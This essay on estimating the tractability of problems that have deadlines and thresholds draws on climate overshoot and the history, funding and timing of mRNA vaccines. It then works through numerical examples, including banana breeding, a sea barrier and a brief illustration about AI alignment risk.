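One well-known climate deadline passed in 2020. "Three years to safeguard our climate", a 2017 essay in *Nature* by seven prominent figures in climate policy, had warned that the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after that year. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) revisited the essay when the deadline arrived. Emissions had not fallen, and the warning was roughly right about 1.5°C but too pessimistic about 2°C. A deadline for meeting a target can therefore be accurate and still look like a false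 alarm to anyone who took it for a prediction of catastrophe.

The risk to credibility seems easier to avoid than Asayama and colleagues suggest, if people who announce a deadline say what it is for. The claim "Emissions must fall by this date to keep warming below 1.5°C" remains true after the date has passed. "We have 12 years to save the planet" implies that later work is worthless, but most climate deadlines are soft, and a late cut in emissions keeps most of its value.

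### Passing 1.5°C

UNEP now says that warming can no longer be limited to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. In the best pathway it assessed, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around the middle of the century and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. The table compares the emissions cuts this pathway requires with the cuts countries have promised, both relative to 2025 emissions.

| Year | Cut needed for the best pathway | Cut if countries keep their latest pledges |
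|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 5–8% |
| 2035 | 45% | 11–15% |

So far, countries have neither sharply increased their efforts nor broadly given up as the 1.5°C limit approaches. Greenhouse gas emissions were almost unchanged in 2025, and UNEP finds little overall progress in aligning policies with pledges. The United States has left the Paris Agreement. But a majority of countries voted in the UN General Assembly in May 2026 to urge action to keep to 1.5°C, and Down To Earth reports that the Paris Agreement has lowered expected warming in 2100 from 3.6°C to 2.6°C. None of this shows whether the deadline itself made people try harder or give up, because wars, elections and the falling price of solar power also affected emissions.

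Asayama and colleagues warned that governments might extend the deadline by allowing warming to exceed the limit for a while, and the official goal has since changed in this way. UNEP's new report, subtitled *The Point of Return*, sets out a path back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Asayama and colleagues also feared that governments would gain time by reflecting sunlight away from Earth, which could hold temperatures down while emissions continued. The world could make up for this delay only by removing carbon dioxide on a large scale.

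UNEP estimates that returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. If removal cools the planet as much per tonne as emission warms it, this would lower temperatures by about 0.14°C, roughly half of the fall needed from the peak. Forster and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for a small overshoot but less reliable for a large one. The rest of the fall would have to come from other changes, such as lower methane emissions. Cooling also wouldn't restore an ice sheet that had already begun to collapse.

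Spread evenly over the rest of the century, 320 billion tonnes is a little over 4 billion tonnes a year. The Global Carbon Budget 2026 finds that new removal technologies still remove less in a year than burning fossil fuels emits in 30 minutes, about 2.2 million tonnes. Tree planting could supply part of the difference, but without it those technologies would have to grow about 2,000-fold.

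## The research behind the 2020 mRNA vaccines

Climate scientists can estimate when warming will pass 1.5°C, but nobody in 2015 could predict when the next pandemic would start. By then, researchers had worked on mRNA vaccines for more than 20 years without getting one approved. In December 2020, regulators authorised two, both against COVID-19.

Messenger RNA (mRNA) is the molecule that cells use as a template for making proteins. The COVID-19 vaccines contain mRNA for the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The recipient's cells make copies of the spike, and the immune system learns to recognise it before exposure to the virus.

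### Four components

A team at Harvard worked out how to make mRNA in the laboratory in the 1980s, and researchers first tested an mRNA vaccine in mice in 1993. But lab-made mRNA caused inflammation, because immune cells reacted to it as they would to an infection.

In *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors* (2005), Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues reported a way to prevent much of this reaction. RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, called nucleosides, and human cells chemically modify many of theirs. The researchers made RNA in which modified versions replaced one or two of the four kinds. They added it to human dendritic cells, which alert the immune system to infection, and measured the inflammatory signals the cells released. Ordinary lab-made RNA set off a strong response, while modified RNA generally set off a much weaker one or none. In a chain of 1,571 nucleosides,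 14 to 29 modifications were enough to halve the response. Three years later, Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that one modified nucleoside, pseudouridine, also made mRNA more stable and led cells to make more protein from it.

mRNA also needs protection, because it breaks down easily and rarely enters a cell unaided. In the late 1980s, Robert Malone mixed lab-made mRNA with positively charged fat droplets developed by the biochemist Philip Felgner, according to UCI News' *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021). Pieter Cullis and his colleagues at the University of British Columbia later pioneered lipid nanoparticles, tiny fat particles that protect the mRNA and carry it into cells.

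The last component was the right form of the spike. The protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and its shape before fusion is the better target for a vaccine. Researchers learned this from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common childhood infection, while investigating why a vaccine had failed in 1966. In *Immunogenicity and structures of a rationally designed prefusion MERS-CoV spike antigen*, Pallesen, Wang and colleagues (2017) changed two amino acids in the spike of MERS, a deadly coronavirus discovered in 2012, to hold it in its earlier shape. This greatly increased how much protein they could produce and led to potent antibody responses. Both of the 2020 vaccines use the same alteration.

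| Component | What it could do by 2019 | What it lacked without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Lab-made mRNA | Make cells produce a chosen protein | Caused inflammation and broke down before reaching enough cells |
| Modified nucleosides | Reduce inflammation and increase protein production | No way into cells and no protein to target |
| Lipid nanoparticles | Carry RNA into cells | No benefit without a useful cargo |
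| Stabilised spike | Draw strong antibody responses | No fast way to produce it for a new virus |

Each component of the vaccines was worth more once the others were in place, as with the nine ratifications that the test-ban treaty still needs. But some components also had other uses. In 2018, US regulators approved a drug that uses lipid nanoparticles to treat a rare nerve disease, so research on the particles had already helped patients before the pandemic.

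### From genome to authorisation

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese researchers publish the virus's genome | 0 |
| 13 January | Moderna, a US company, settles on a vaccine design | 2 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech begin their large efficacy trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech report more than 90% efficacy | 303 |
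| 16 November | Moderna reports 94.5% efficacy | 310 |
| 2 December | The United Kingdom authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| 8 December | First dose outside a trial | 332 |
| 11 and 18 December | The United States authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines | 335 and 342 |

Earlier research saved time mainly before the first injection. The design took two days because scientists already knew which protein to use, how to stabilise it and how to deliver it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) needed 20 months to get from the genetic sequence of the 2003 SARS coronavirus to a first human trial, and by then the outbreak was over. For Zika in 2016, the NIH needed just over three months, with a DNA vaccine. Part of the gain since 2003 therefore came from general experience with gene-based vaccines and did not depend on modified mRNA.

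High infection rates shortened the efficacy trials. Researchers give half the volunteers a vaccine and half a placebo, then wait until enough people fall ill to compare the groups. In the Pfizer–BioNTech trial, 162 people in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group fell ill, which gives an efficacy of 95%. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases and has 15,000 people in its placebo group. The cases take two months to accumulate if 0.5% of that group falls ill each month, but 20 months if only 0.05% does. An equally effective vaccine for a rarer disease could therefore miss its deadline.

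Emergency money let companies overlap steps they usually take one at a time. A company normally waits for good trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because most candidates fail. In 2020 the US government funded trials and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If the vaccines had failed, much of the early production would have been wasted.

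*Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that did not develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. It attributes the two companies' speed to years of research and clinical trials on other diseases, and to government support. A comparison of three companies can't show how many months each factor saved. The savings also can't simply be added together. The companies would have had no mRNA candidate to test in March without the earlier research, and even a good candidate could have waited years for approval without the emergency money and the high infection rates.

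### Public spending before and after the outbreak

*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (2023) estimates what the US government paid. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues used patents and published histories of the vaccines to identify 205 researchers, then found the NIH grants behind those researchers' papers. They added contracts from the Department of Defense and BARDA, a federal agency that develops defences against health emergencies. The table gives their results in millions of 2022 dollars.

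| Purpose | 1985–2019 | January 2020 to March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic and translational science | 89 | 50 |
| Vaccine development, including some trials | 220 | – |
| Other clinical trials | 27 | 2,258 |
| Manufacturing capacity | – | 58 |
| Purchases of doses | – | 29,210 |
| Total | 337 | 31,575 |

The science before 2020 cost less than 0.3% of the whole sum. Leaving out the purchases, spending on research and development grew eightfold after the outbreak, or three doublings in 27 months. A logarithmic model would give these three doublings the same value as any earlier three. In practice, they paid for trials of a product that earlier spending had made possible, and no sum could have repeated decades of research in the first months of 2020. (As Cotton-Barratt's vaccine example showed, global vaccination also had a large minimum cost.)

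Lalani and colleagues consider the $337 million a substantial underestimate. It leaves out spending by companies, foundations and other governments, including Canada's support for lipid nanoparticles and Germany's support for BioNTech's founders. It also leaves out $5.9 billion in NIH grants that they judged only indirectly related. A broader study that they cite put NIH spending on mRNA vaccines before 2020 at $943 million.

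### What a few months were worth

Estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines differ widely. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), Watson, Barnsley and colleagues simulated how the virus would have spread in 185 countries and territories without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year if official death counts are right, and 19.8 million if the model is fitted to excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the normal number. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 2.5 million deaths (range 1.4 to 4.0 million) in 2020–2024, using more conservative assumptions about how deadly infections were and how well vaccines protected people. They attributed 57% of these prevented deaths to the Omicron period, which began in late 2021, leaving roughly 1.1 million for the first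 year.

Suppose vaccination had begun three months later everywhere and then followed the same course. If vaccines prevented the same number of deaths every month, the delay would have reduced the first year's total by a quarter. More realistically, the monthly number rose as more people received doses. If it rose steadily from zero, the delay would have reduced the total by 1 − (9/12)², or 44%.

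| Basis of the estimate | Deaths prevented in the first year | Cost of a three-month delay, even benefit | Cost of a three-month delay, rising benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, excess deaths | 19.8 million | 5.0 million | 8.7 million |
| Watson and colleagues, reported deaths | 14.4 million | 3.6 million | 6.3 million |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | About 1.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.5 million |

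This rough calculation ignores the timing of dangerous variants. It also ignores that people might have responded to a delay by staying at home longer, which would have saved some lives but caused serious social harm. The figures cover every type of COVID-19 vaccine. A delay to the mRNA vaccines alone would have caused fewer deaths than a delay to all of them, because the United Kingdom authorised the AstraZeneca vaccine on 30 December 2020 and several countries were already using vaccines made from inactivated virus.

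Even so, the lowest figure in the table is about 300,000 deaths, or more than 3,000 for each day of delay. Almost all of this value depended on the vaccines arriving during a pandemic. A three-month delay that moved the end of the research from 2011 to 2012 would have made little difference.

### An estimate made in 2015

An analyst assessing mRNA vaccines in 2015 would have found a human trial of a rabies vaccine that began in 2013 and a new trial of a flu vaccine, but no mRNA vaccine on the market. By Lalani's figures, the US government had directly invested at most $188 million by then. That excludes BARDA's $148 million award to Moderna for a Zika vaccine, which came in 2016.

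That award and further NIH grants raised total spending by at least 79% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2019. This is close to an actual doubling, so we can check what it achieved. On 31 December 2019 there was still no approved mRNA vaccine, and an evaluator who counted lives saved would have rated the work's tractability at zero. A year later, the same evaluator would have credited the same spending with a share of one of the most valuable medical advances in decades.

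The analyst in 2015 could have done better by estimating how much sooner extra money would make the technology ready. Suppose a pandemic suited to mRNA vaccines has a 2% chance of starting in any given year, and doubling spending would make the technology ready two years sooner. By the speed-up formula, the doubling has about a 4% chance of making the technology ready for a pandemic it would otherwise miss. If "the problem" is being ready in time, tractability is about 4% per doubling, within Kwa's range of 1% to 100%.

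Suppose also that being ready would bring vaccination forward by three months in a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. The expected benefit is then 4% of the losses in the table above, or between 12,000 and 350,000 lives. At $188 million, each life saved would cost between about $540 and $16,000.

The 2% and the two years are guesses, and somebody in 2015 could reasonably have halved or doubled either. But the calculation gives a positive estimate, while a count of past results gives zero. Even if every assumption is correct, a 2% chance each year leaves an 82% chance that no such pandemic starts within ten years, so a decade without one would be little evidence against the bet.

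### How much of the story is hindsight

Few of the people involved in this research before 2020 could have described it as steady progress towards a COVID-19 vaccine. The summary of the 2005 paper by Karikó and colleagues discusses how the immune system tells the body's own RNA from that of bacteria or dying tissue, and it doesn't mention vaccines. According to the Progress Educational Trust, Weissman told the BBC that people who heard his talks advised him to do something worthwhile instead because "mRNA will never work".

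Doubts persisted after the outbreak began. *Progress and Prospects on Vaccine Development against SARS-CoV-2*, a review written in early 2020, cautioned that mRNA vaccines might need extra time for quality standards and safety checks because none had reached the market. It expected Moderna's first human trial by the end of April, but the trial began in mid-March. The Nobel Prize's *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), the scientific background to Karikó and Weissman's award, recalls that few people expected any vaccine in time to help. So experts in 2015 may have underrated the technology's prospects, though people may also overrate them in hindsight.

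The COVID-19 vaccine made by CureVac, a German company, is close to a test of one component. It used lipid nanoparticles and a stabilised spike but unmodified mRNA. In a large trial in 2021, its efficacy was only 48%, about half that of the other two vaccines. Many scientists blamed the unmodified mRNA, since its side effects had limited the dose to 12 micrograms, compared with 30 for Pfizer–BioNTech and 100 for Moderna. CureVac blamed new variants of the virus, which were much more common during its trial than during the other two. Both explanations are plausible, so the comparison is good but not conclusive evidence that the 2005 discovery mattered.

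CureVac's failure also shows that an investor in 2015 who was right about mRNA could easily have backed the wrong version of it. The company had run that first human trial of a rabies vaccine in 2013, with support from the US Department of Defense. *mRNA vaccines for COVID-19* (Park, Lagniton and colleagues, 2021) reviewed seven mRNA candidates, only two of which had reached the public by then.

Other types of vaccine also succeeded. Developers tried almost every known approach in 2020, and one of the first three vaccines in worldwide use was AstraZeneca's, which uses a harmless virus to deliver the gene for the spike. It worked without the stabilising change from the MERS research, so that change was helpful but not essential to every COVID-19 vaccine. If mRNA had failed, the world would still have had vaccines within about a year of the genome's publication, though there would have been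 fewer doses and, in most comparisons, the vaccines would have been less effective. The value of mRNA research is how much better the actual outcome was than that one, which is much less than the value of all COVID-19 vaccines.

Public and private funders spent about $15 billion on HIV vaccines between 2000 and 2019, roughly 45 times Lalani's figure for mRNA, but there is still no HIV vaccine. Some of the work did help coronavirus researchers. An analyst who looked only at approved products in 2015 would have found none in either field.

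The search behind the $337 million figure relied on hindsight, since it started from the patents of vaccines that had worked. The figure is therefore a good measure of what those vaccines cost, but not of what it costs to produce a success. The NIH spent $17.2 billion on all vaccine technologies before 2020, 18 times the $943 million that the same study attributed to mRNA. A funder who couldn't tell in advance which technology would matter had to pay for some of the others too. Multiplying by 18 would overcorrect, though, because some of those technologies also produced useful vaccines.

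One can allow for this in the estimate for 2015 by including the chance that mRNA vaccines would work at all. If that chance was one in five, the cost per life saved rises fivefold, to between $2,700 and $80,000. The research still looks like a bargain at $2,700, but at $80,000 many other health programmes would have been a better use of the money, even though the vaccines succeeded.

### The 2025 cancellations

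The US government has since cut its support for mRNA vaccines. In May 2025 it cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases. On 5 August HHS, the US health department, announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones. A few contracts in their final stages could continue, and the decision did not affect the department's other uses of mRNA. The two cuts total almost four times what the government had directly invested in the technology before 2020.

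The original trials found that the vaccines prevented about 95% of illness, and even Ioannidis estimated that COVID-19 vaccines of all types prevented millions of deaths. Protection against infection did weaken as the virus changed. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that the vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against upper-airway infections such as COVID-19 and flu, but a vaccine that is poor at stopping mild infections can still be very good at preventing deaths.

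Marty Makary, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave a different reason. BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* reports that he said companies had earned more than $50 billion from mRNA vaccines and "can fund their own research". This argument is reasonable when applied to a seasonal flu vaccine, which a company can sell every year, but weaker when applied to a bird flu vaccine, which may have no buyers except governments until a pandemic starts.

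So far, private money has not filled the gap. Moderna's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, because of growing opposition to vaccines among US officials, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). Weissman told Undark that new companies had helped only with very specific projects. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership, gave Moderna $54 million, about 7% of the value of the cancelled contract.

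Moderna's seasonal flu vaccine has done better. The FDA refused to review it in early 2026 but reversed that decision a week later. In June, Alvarado (2026) reported in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* that agency scientists saw shortcomings in the data, but an advisory panel then supported the vaccine unanimously. By mid-August the FDA had approved it. Pecci (2026) warns in *FDA nod is just the first hurdle* that public distrust of mRNA and the timetable for choosing each year's flu strains could still limit the vaccine's use. Sales would help keep factories and skilled staff available for an emergency, which is part of what the cancelled contracts had paid for.

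The harm from the cuts will be as hard to observe as the benefit of the earlier research was. If the cuts delay a pandemic flu vaccine by two years, and such a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, there is about a 96% chance that the delay causes no deaths. Otherwise, it could cause hundreds of thousands or millions. Several years without a pandemic would therefore be only weak evidence that the government was right to cancel the projects.

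## What to estimate in place of one tractability number

The estimate for mRNA vaccines in 2015 concerned a particular outcome, being ready when a pandemic began, and a particular increase in spending. An analyst can treat other problems with thresholds or deadlines in the same way:

1. State the outcome, and the date or event after which it loses value. "A working vaccine before the next pandemic" is specific enough, but "progress on vaccines" is not.
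2. Choose the resource, the amount on offer and how long it will last. Forecast what other people will spend before the deadline, and whether the contribution would change that.
3. Choose probability distributions for the difficulty and the deadline, and estimate the chance that the problem has no solution at all.
4. Calculate the chance of success in time with and without the contribution. The difference takes the place of tractability.
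5. Multiply the difference by the extra value of a solution that arrives in time instead of late. Then add the value of bringing late solutions forward, and of anything useful the work would produce even if it failed.

### A worked example

Suppose banana growers need a variety that resists a fungus before the fungus reaches their country. It is equally likely to arrive in four years or in twelve. Breeders have spent $20 million without success and will spend another $5 million a year. There is an 80% chance that a resistant variety is possible. If it is, the total cost of finding it is log-uniform up to $160 million. A donor offers $3 million for this year, and nobody else will change their spending in response.

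If the fungus arrives in four years, the donation raises total spending by then from $40 million to $43 million, which adds 2.8 percentage points to the chance of success. If it arrives in twelve years, the total rises from $80 million to $83 million, which adds 1.4 points. The average gain is 2.1 points.

A variety that is ready in time would be worth $1 billion. One that came just after the fungus would be worth $600 million, and $10 million less for each further year of delay. The donation raises the chance of being in time by 2.1 percentage points, which is worth 2.1% of the $400 million difference, or $8.4 million. It would also bring a late variety forward by 0.6 years, which is worth about $2.4 million given the 40% chance that a variety will come late. If the work would also give growers a better test for the fungus, worth $1 million whether or not the breeding succeeds, the total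 is $11.8 million, or about $3.90 per dollar donated.

On the same beliefs, a single tractability number gives $18 per dollar, more than four times the first estimate. Each doubling of total spending has about a 27% chance of producing the variety. The donation is a 15% increase on the $20 million already spent, so it would add 5.4 percentage points, worth $54 million if the variety is worth $1 billion. The estimate is higher because it leaves out what breeders will spend before the fungus arrives and counts a late variety as worthless.

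### When the factors depend on each other

An analyst who is unsure about importance and tractability might estimate an average for each and multiply the two. Moorhouse uses a pair of puzzles to show how badly this can go wrong. One pays $1,000, but a player has at most a 0.1% chance of solving it in an hour. The other pays $1 and can almost certainly be solved in that time. Someone flips a coin to choose a puzzle and hides it in a box.

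The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about one half, which suggests that an hour's work is worth about $250. In fact it is worth about $1:

½ × 0.001 × $1,000 + ½ × 0.99 × $1 ≈ $1

(Moorhouse's post misprints the average prize as $5,000.50, so the misleading product there is $2,500.) The averages are correct, but the large prize and the high chance of success never occur together. In general,

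average of (importance × tractability) = average importance × average tractability + covariance

The covariance is negative when importance tends to be high where tractability is low. AI alignment may be such a case. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, companies will solve most of it anyway, leaving a 2% risk of disaster, and doubling outside research would remove half of that risk. If it is hard, the risk is 40% and a doubling would remove only a fiftieth of it. A doubling therefore lowers the risk by 1.0 percentage point in the easy case and 0.8 in the hard one, an average of 0.9. Multiplying the average risk (21%) by the average fraction removed (26%) would instead give 5.5 points.

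Multiplying the averages can also make an estimate too low. High infection rates made COVID-19 vaccines more valuable and also shortened their trials, so this method would have undervalued them. To avoid both errors, the analyst can multiply within each scenario and then average the results.

### Where the boundaries of a problem lie

Even a careful calculation will mislead if it defines the problem differently from one factor to the next. Lizka, an EA Forum author, describes several ways this happens in *ITN 201* (2025), a set of notes on rough calculations with the framework. One is to define the problem so broadly that most of it is out of reach. Suppose a programme aims to vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include another 100,000 in a war zone whom nobody can reach. The problem's importance rises about a thousandfold, while the amount already spent on it hardly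 changes.

The tractability of the redefined programme has also fallen about a thousandfold, so the value of the next dollar is unchanged. But an analyst who relies on Kwa's hundredfold range will lower the tractability estimate by a factor of 100 at most. The programme then looks ten times better than before, although the next dollar would vaccinate the same person. The range doesn't apply here because the redefined programme consists mostly of problems without a plan of attack, which Kwa excluded.

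A similar mistake is to credit one approach with the value of solving the whole problem. Lizka doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk of rogue AI making Earth uninhabitable close to zero. An estimate of that research's importance should therefore count only the part of the risk it could remove.

Estimates of importance and neglectedness can also differ in scope. For example, someone might measure the importance of "improving institutional decision-making" by the value of wiser governments and companies everywhere, but measure its neglectedness by counting only the people who use that phrase to describe their work. The field then looks almost empty, even though many civil servants, auditors and journalists work on the same thing.

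80,000 Hours counts only direct effort and lowers its solvability score to allow for indirect effort. Its example is ageing, where general biomedical research has probably made most of the progress. This is consistent, but the adjustment disappears if an analyst assumes that tractability hardly varies between problems. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrow definitions tend to score well, because people choose the most promising part of a field, such as malaria within global health. Those high scores can be correct, but comparing the best part of one field with the whole of another is unfair.

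Lizka trusts these calculations most for similar problems that are well-defined and fairly narrow, such as malaria and diabetes. For anything else, Lizka advises checking the answer with a very different kind of estimate.

### Three problems that each gain ten points

A tractability figure can be correct for a doubling of spending and still mislead a donor who has a different amount to give. Suppose there are three problems that would be equally valuable to solve. People have spent $100 million on each, none is solved, and no other money is coming.

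- The smooth problem is a piece of research. Its difficulty is log-uniform over the next ten doublings.
- The threshold problem is a half-built sea barrier, which is useless until someone finishes it. Its total cost will be about $250 million, with a two-thirds chance that this is right to within a factor of 1.19.
- The deadline problem has to be solved within three years. There is a 25% chance that the necessary sequence of steps will fit into that time. If it does, the difficulty is log-uniform up to $566 million.

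The benefits of solving either of the first two problems would be spread evenly over the next 50 years, so a five-year delay loses a tenth of them. A late solution to the third is worthless. The table gives the expected gain as a percentage of the value of a prompt solution.

| Extra money | Smooth | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million now (a 1% increase) | 0.14 | Practically zero | 0.14 |
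| $100 million now (a doubling) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $900 million now (a tenfold increase) | 33 | 100 | 25 |
| $100 million in five years | 9 | 9 | 0 |

All three problems would score 6 for solvability on 80,000 Hours' scale, but a donor with $1 million should ignore the barrier, while a foundation with $900 million should finish it. Even $200 million would give an 85% chance of completing the barrier, but it would gain 16 points on either of the other problems. The deadline problem gains less than the smooth problem from a tenfold increase in funding because money can't shorten the sequence of steps. A donor whose money is tied up for five years can rule out the deadline problem.

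The small donor's choice also depends on how much other people have promised. If others had already promised another $150 million for the barrier, an extra $1 million would add 0.9 percentage points to its chance of completion, more than six times what it would add to the smooth problem.

### When a rough number is good enough

The full procedure needs more guesses than a single score does, and each guess can be wrong. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The balance of evidence did not favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% larger errors on average.

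These studies were about forecasts, not choices between causes. Green and Armstrong call a forecasting method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it. They count splitting a problem into parts as simple, though they warn that errors may multiply when the parts are multiplied. Their evidence is therefore a better argument against a model with 40 inputs, like the one Cook and Corlouer built for AI safety spending, than against five steps that a donor can follow with a calculator.

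*Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) examines the effect of adding detail to a model without data to check the results against, which is the usual situation in cause prioritisation. In more than two million artificial models, extra inputs and interactions tended to widen the range of results, though not always.

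However, a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate. In one of their examples, researchers estimating how much water a crop needs have to choose between formulas whose results can differ by a factor of two. Choosing one formula makes the answer look more certain only because it hides the disagreement. Leaving the deadline out of a tractability estimate can have the same effect.

Extra detail improves an estimate only when it removes more error than it adds. Suppose each guess is typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the errors are independent. The product of three guesses is then typically wrong by a factor of about 7, and the product of six by about 15. Adding three guesses to the original three therefore helps only if leaving them out would typically cause an error of more than a factor of about 7.

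By this standard, someone screening causes could have used the simple figure for the banana research, which was too high by a factor of less than five. But for a donor with $1 million, a single tractability number for the sea barrier overstates the gain by a factor of tens of thousands.

Screening also has to be quick. At a week per cause, one person would need about 20 years to investigate 1,000 causes. At an hour each, the same person could score them all in six months and then spend a year investigating the 50 with the highest scores. *Against neglectedness* objects that neglectedness is much weaker evidence than even a shallow investigation. That is probably true for any one cause, but the objection doesn't help anyone choose which 50 to investigate.

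Supporters and critics of the framework both accept a limited role for rough scores. 80,000 Hours considers an informal version of its framework good enough for many situations, and uses its numerical scores to compare problems, not to predict absolute impact. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* quotes a description of the framework as "simply a heuristic" that can miss outstanding opportunities outside the causes it ranks highly. A critic with a short post in *Cause prioritization*, an EA Forum collection, thinks neglectedness may be useful for scanning thousands of causes, but would rather estimate the effect of extra resources directly because the formal framework replaces one hard question with two.

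The same critic points out that the world spends more than $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy found Nobel Prize-winning work on protein design to support. Rejecting every crowded field would have ruled out that work. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* similarly argues that ranking problems is of little use unless people also look for the best solutions to them.

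Someone screening causes can guard against the largest errors by noting beside each score whether the money on offer would achieve anything if nobody added to it, and whether it would still be useful if it arrived five years late. If either answer is no, the cause needs the full procedure before a donor accepts or rejects it.
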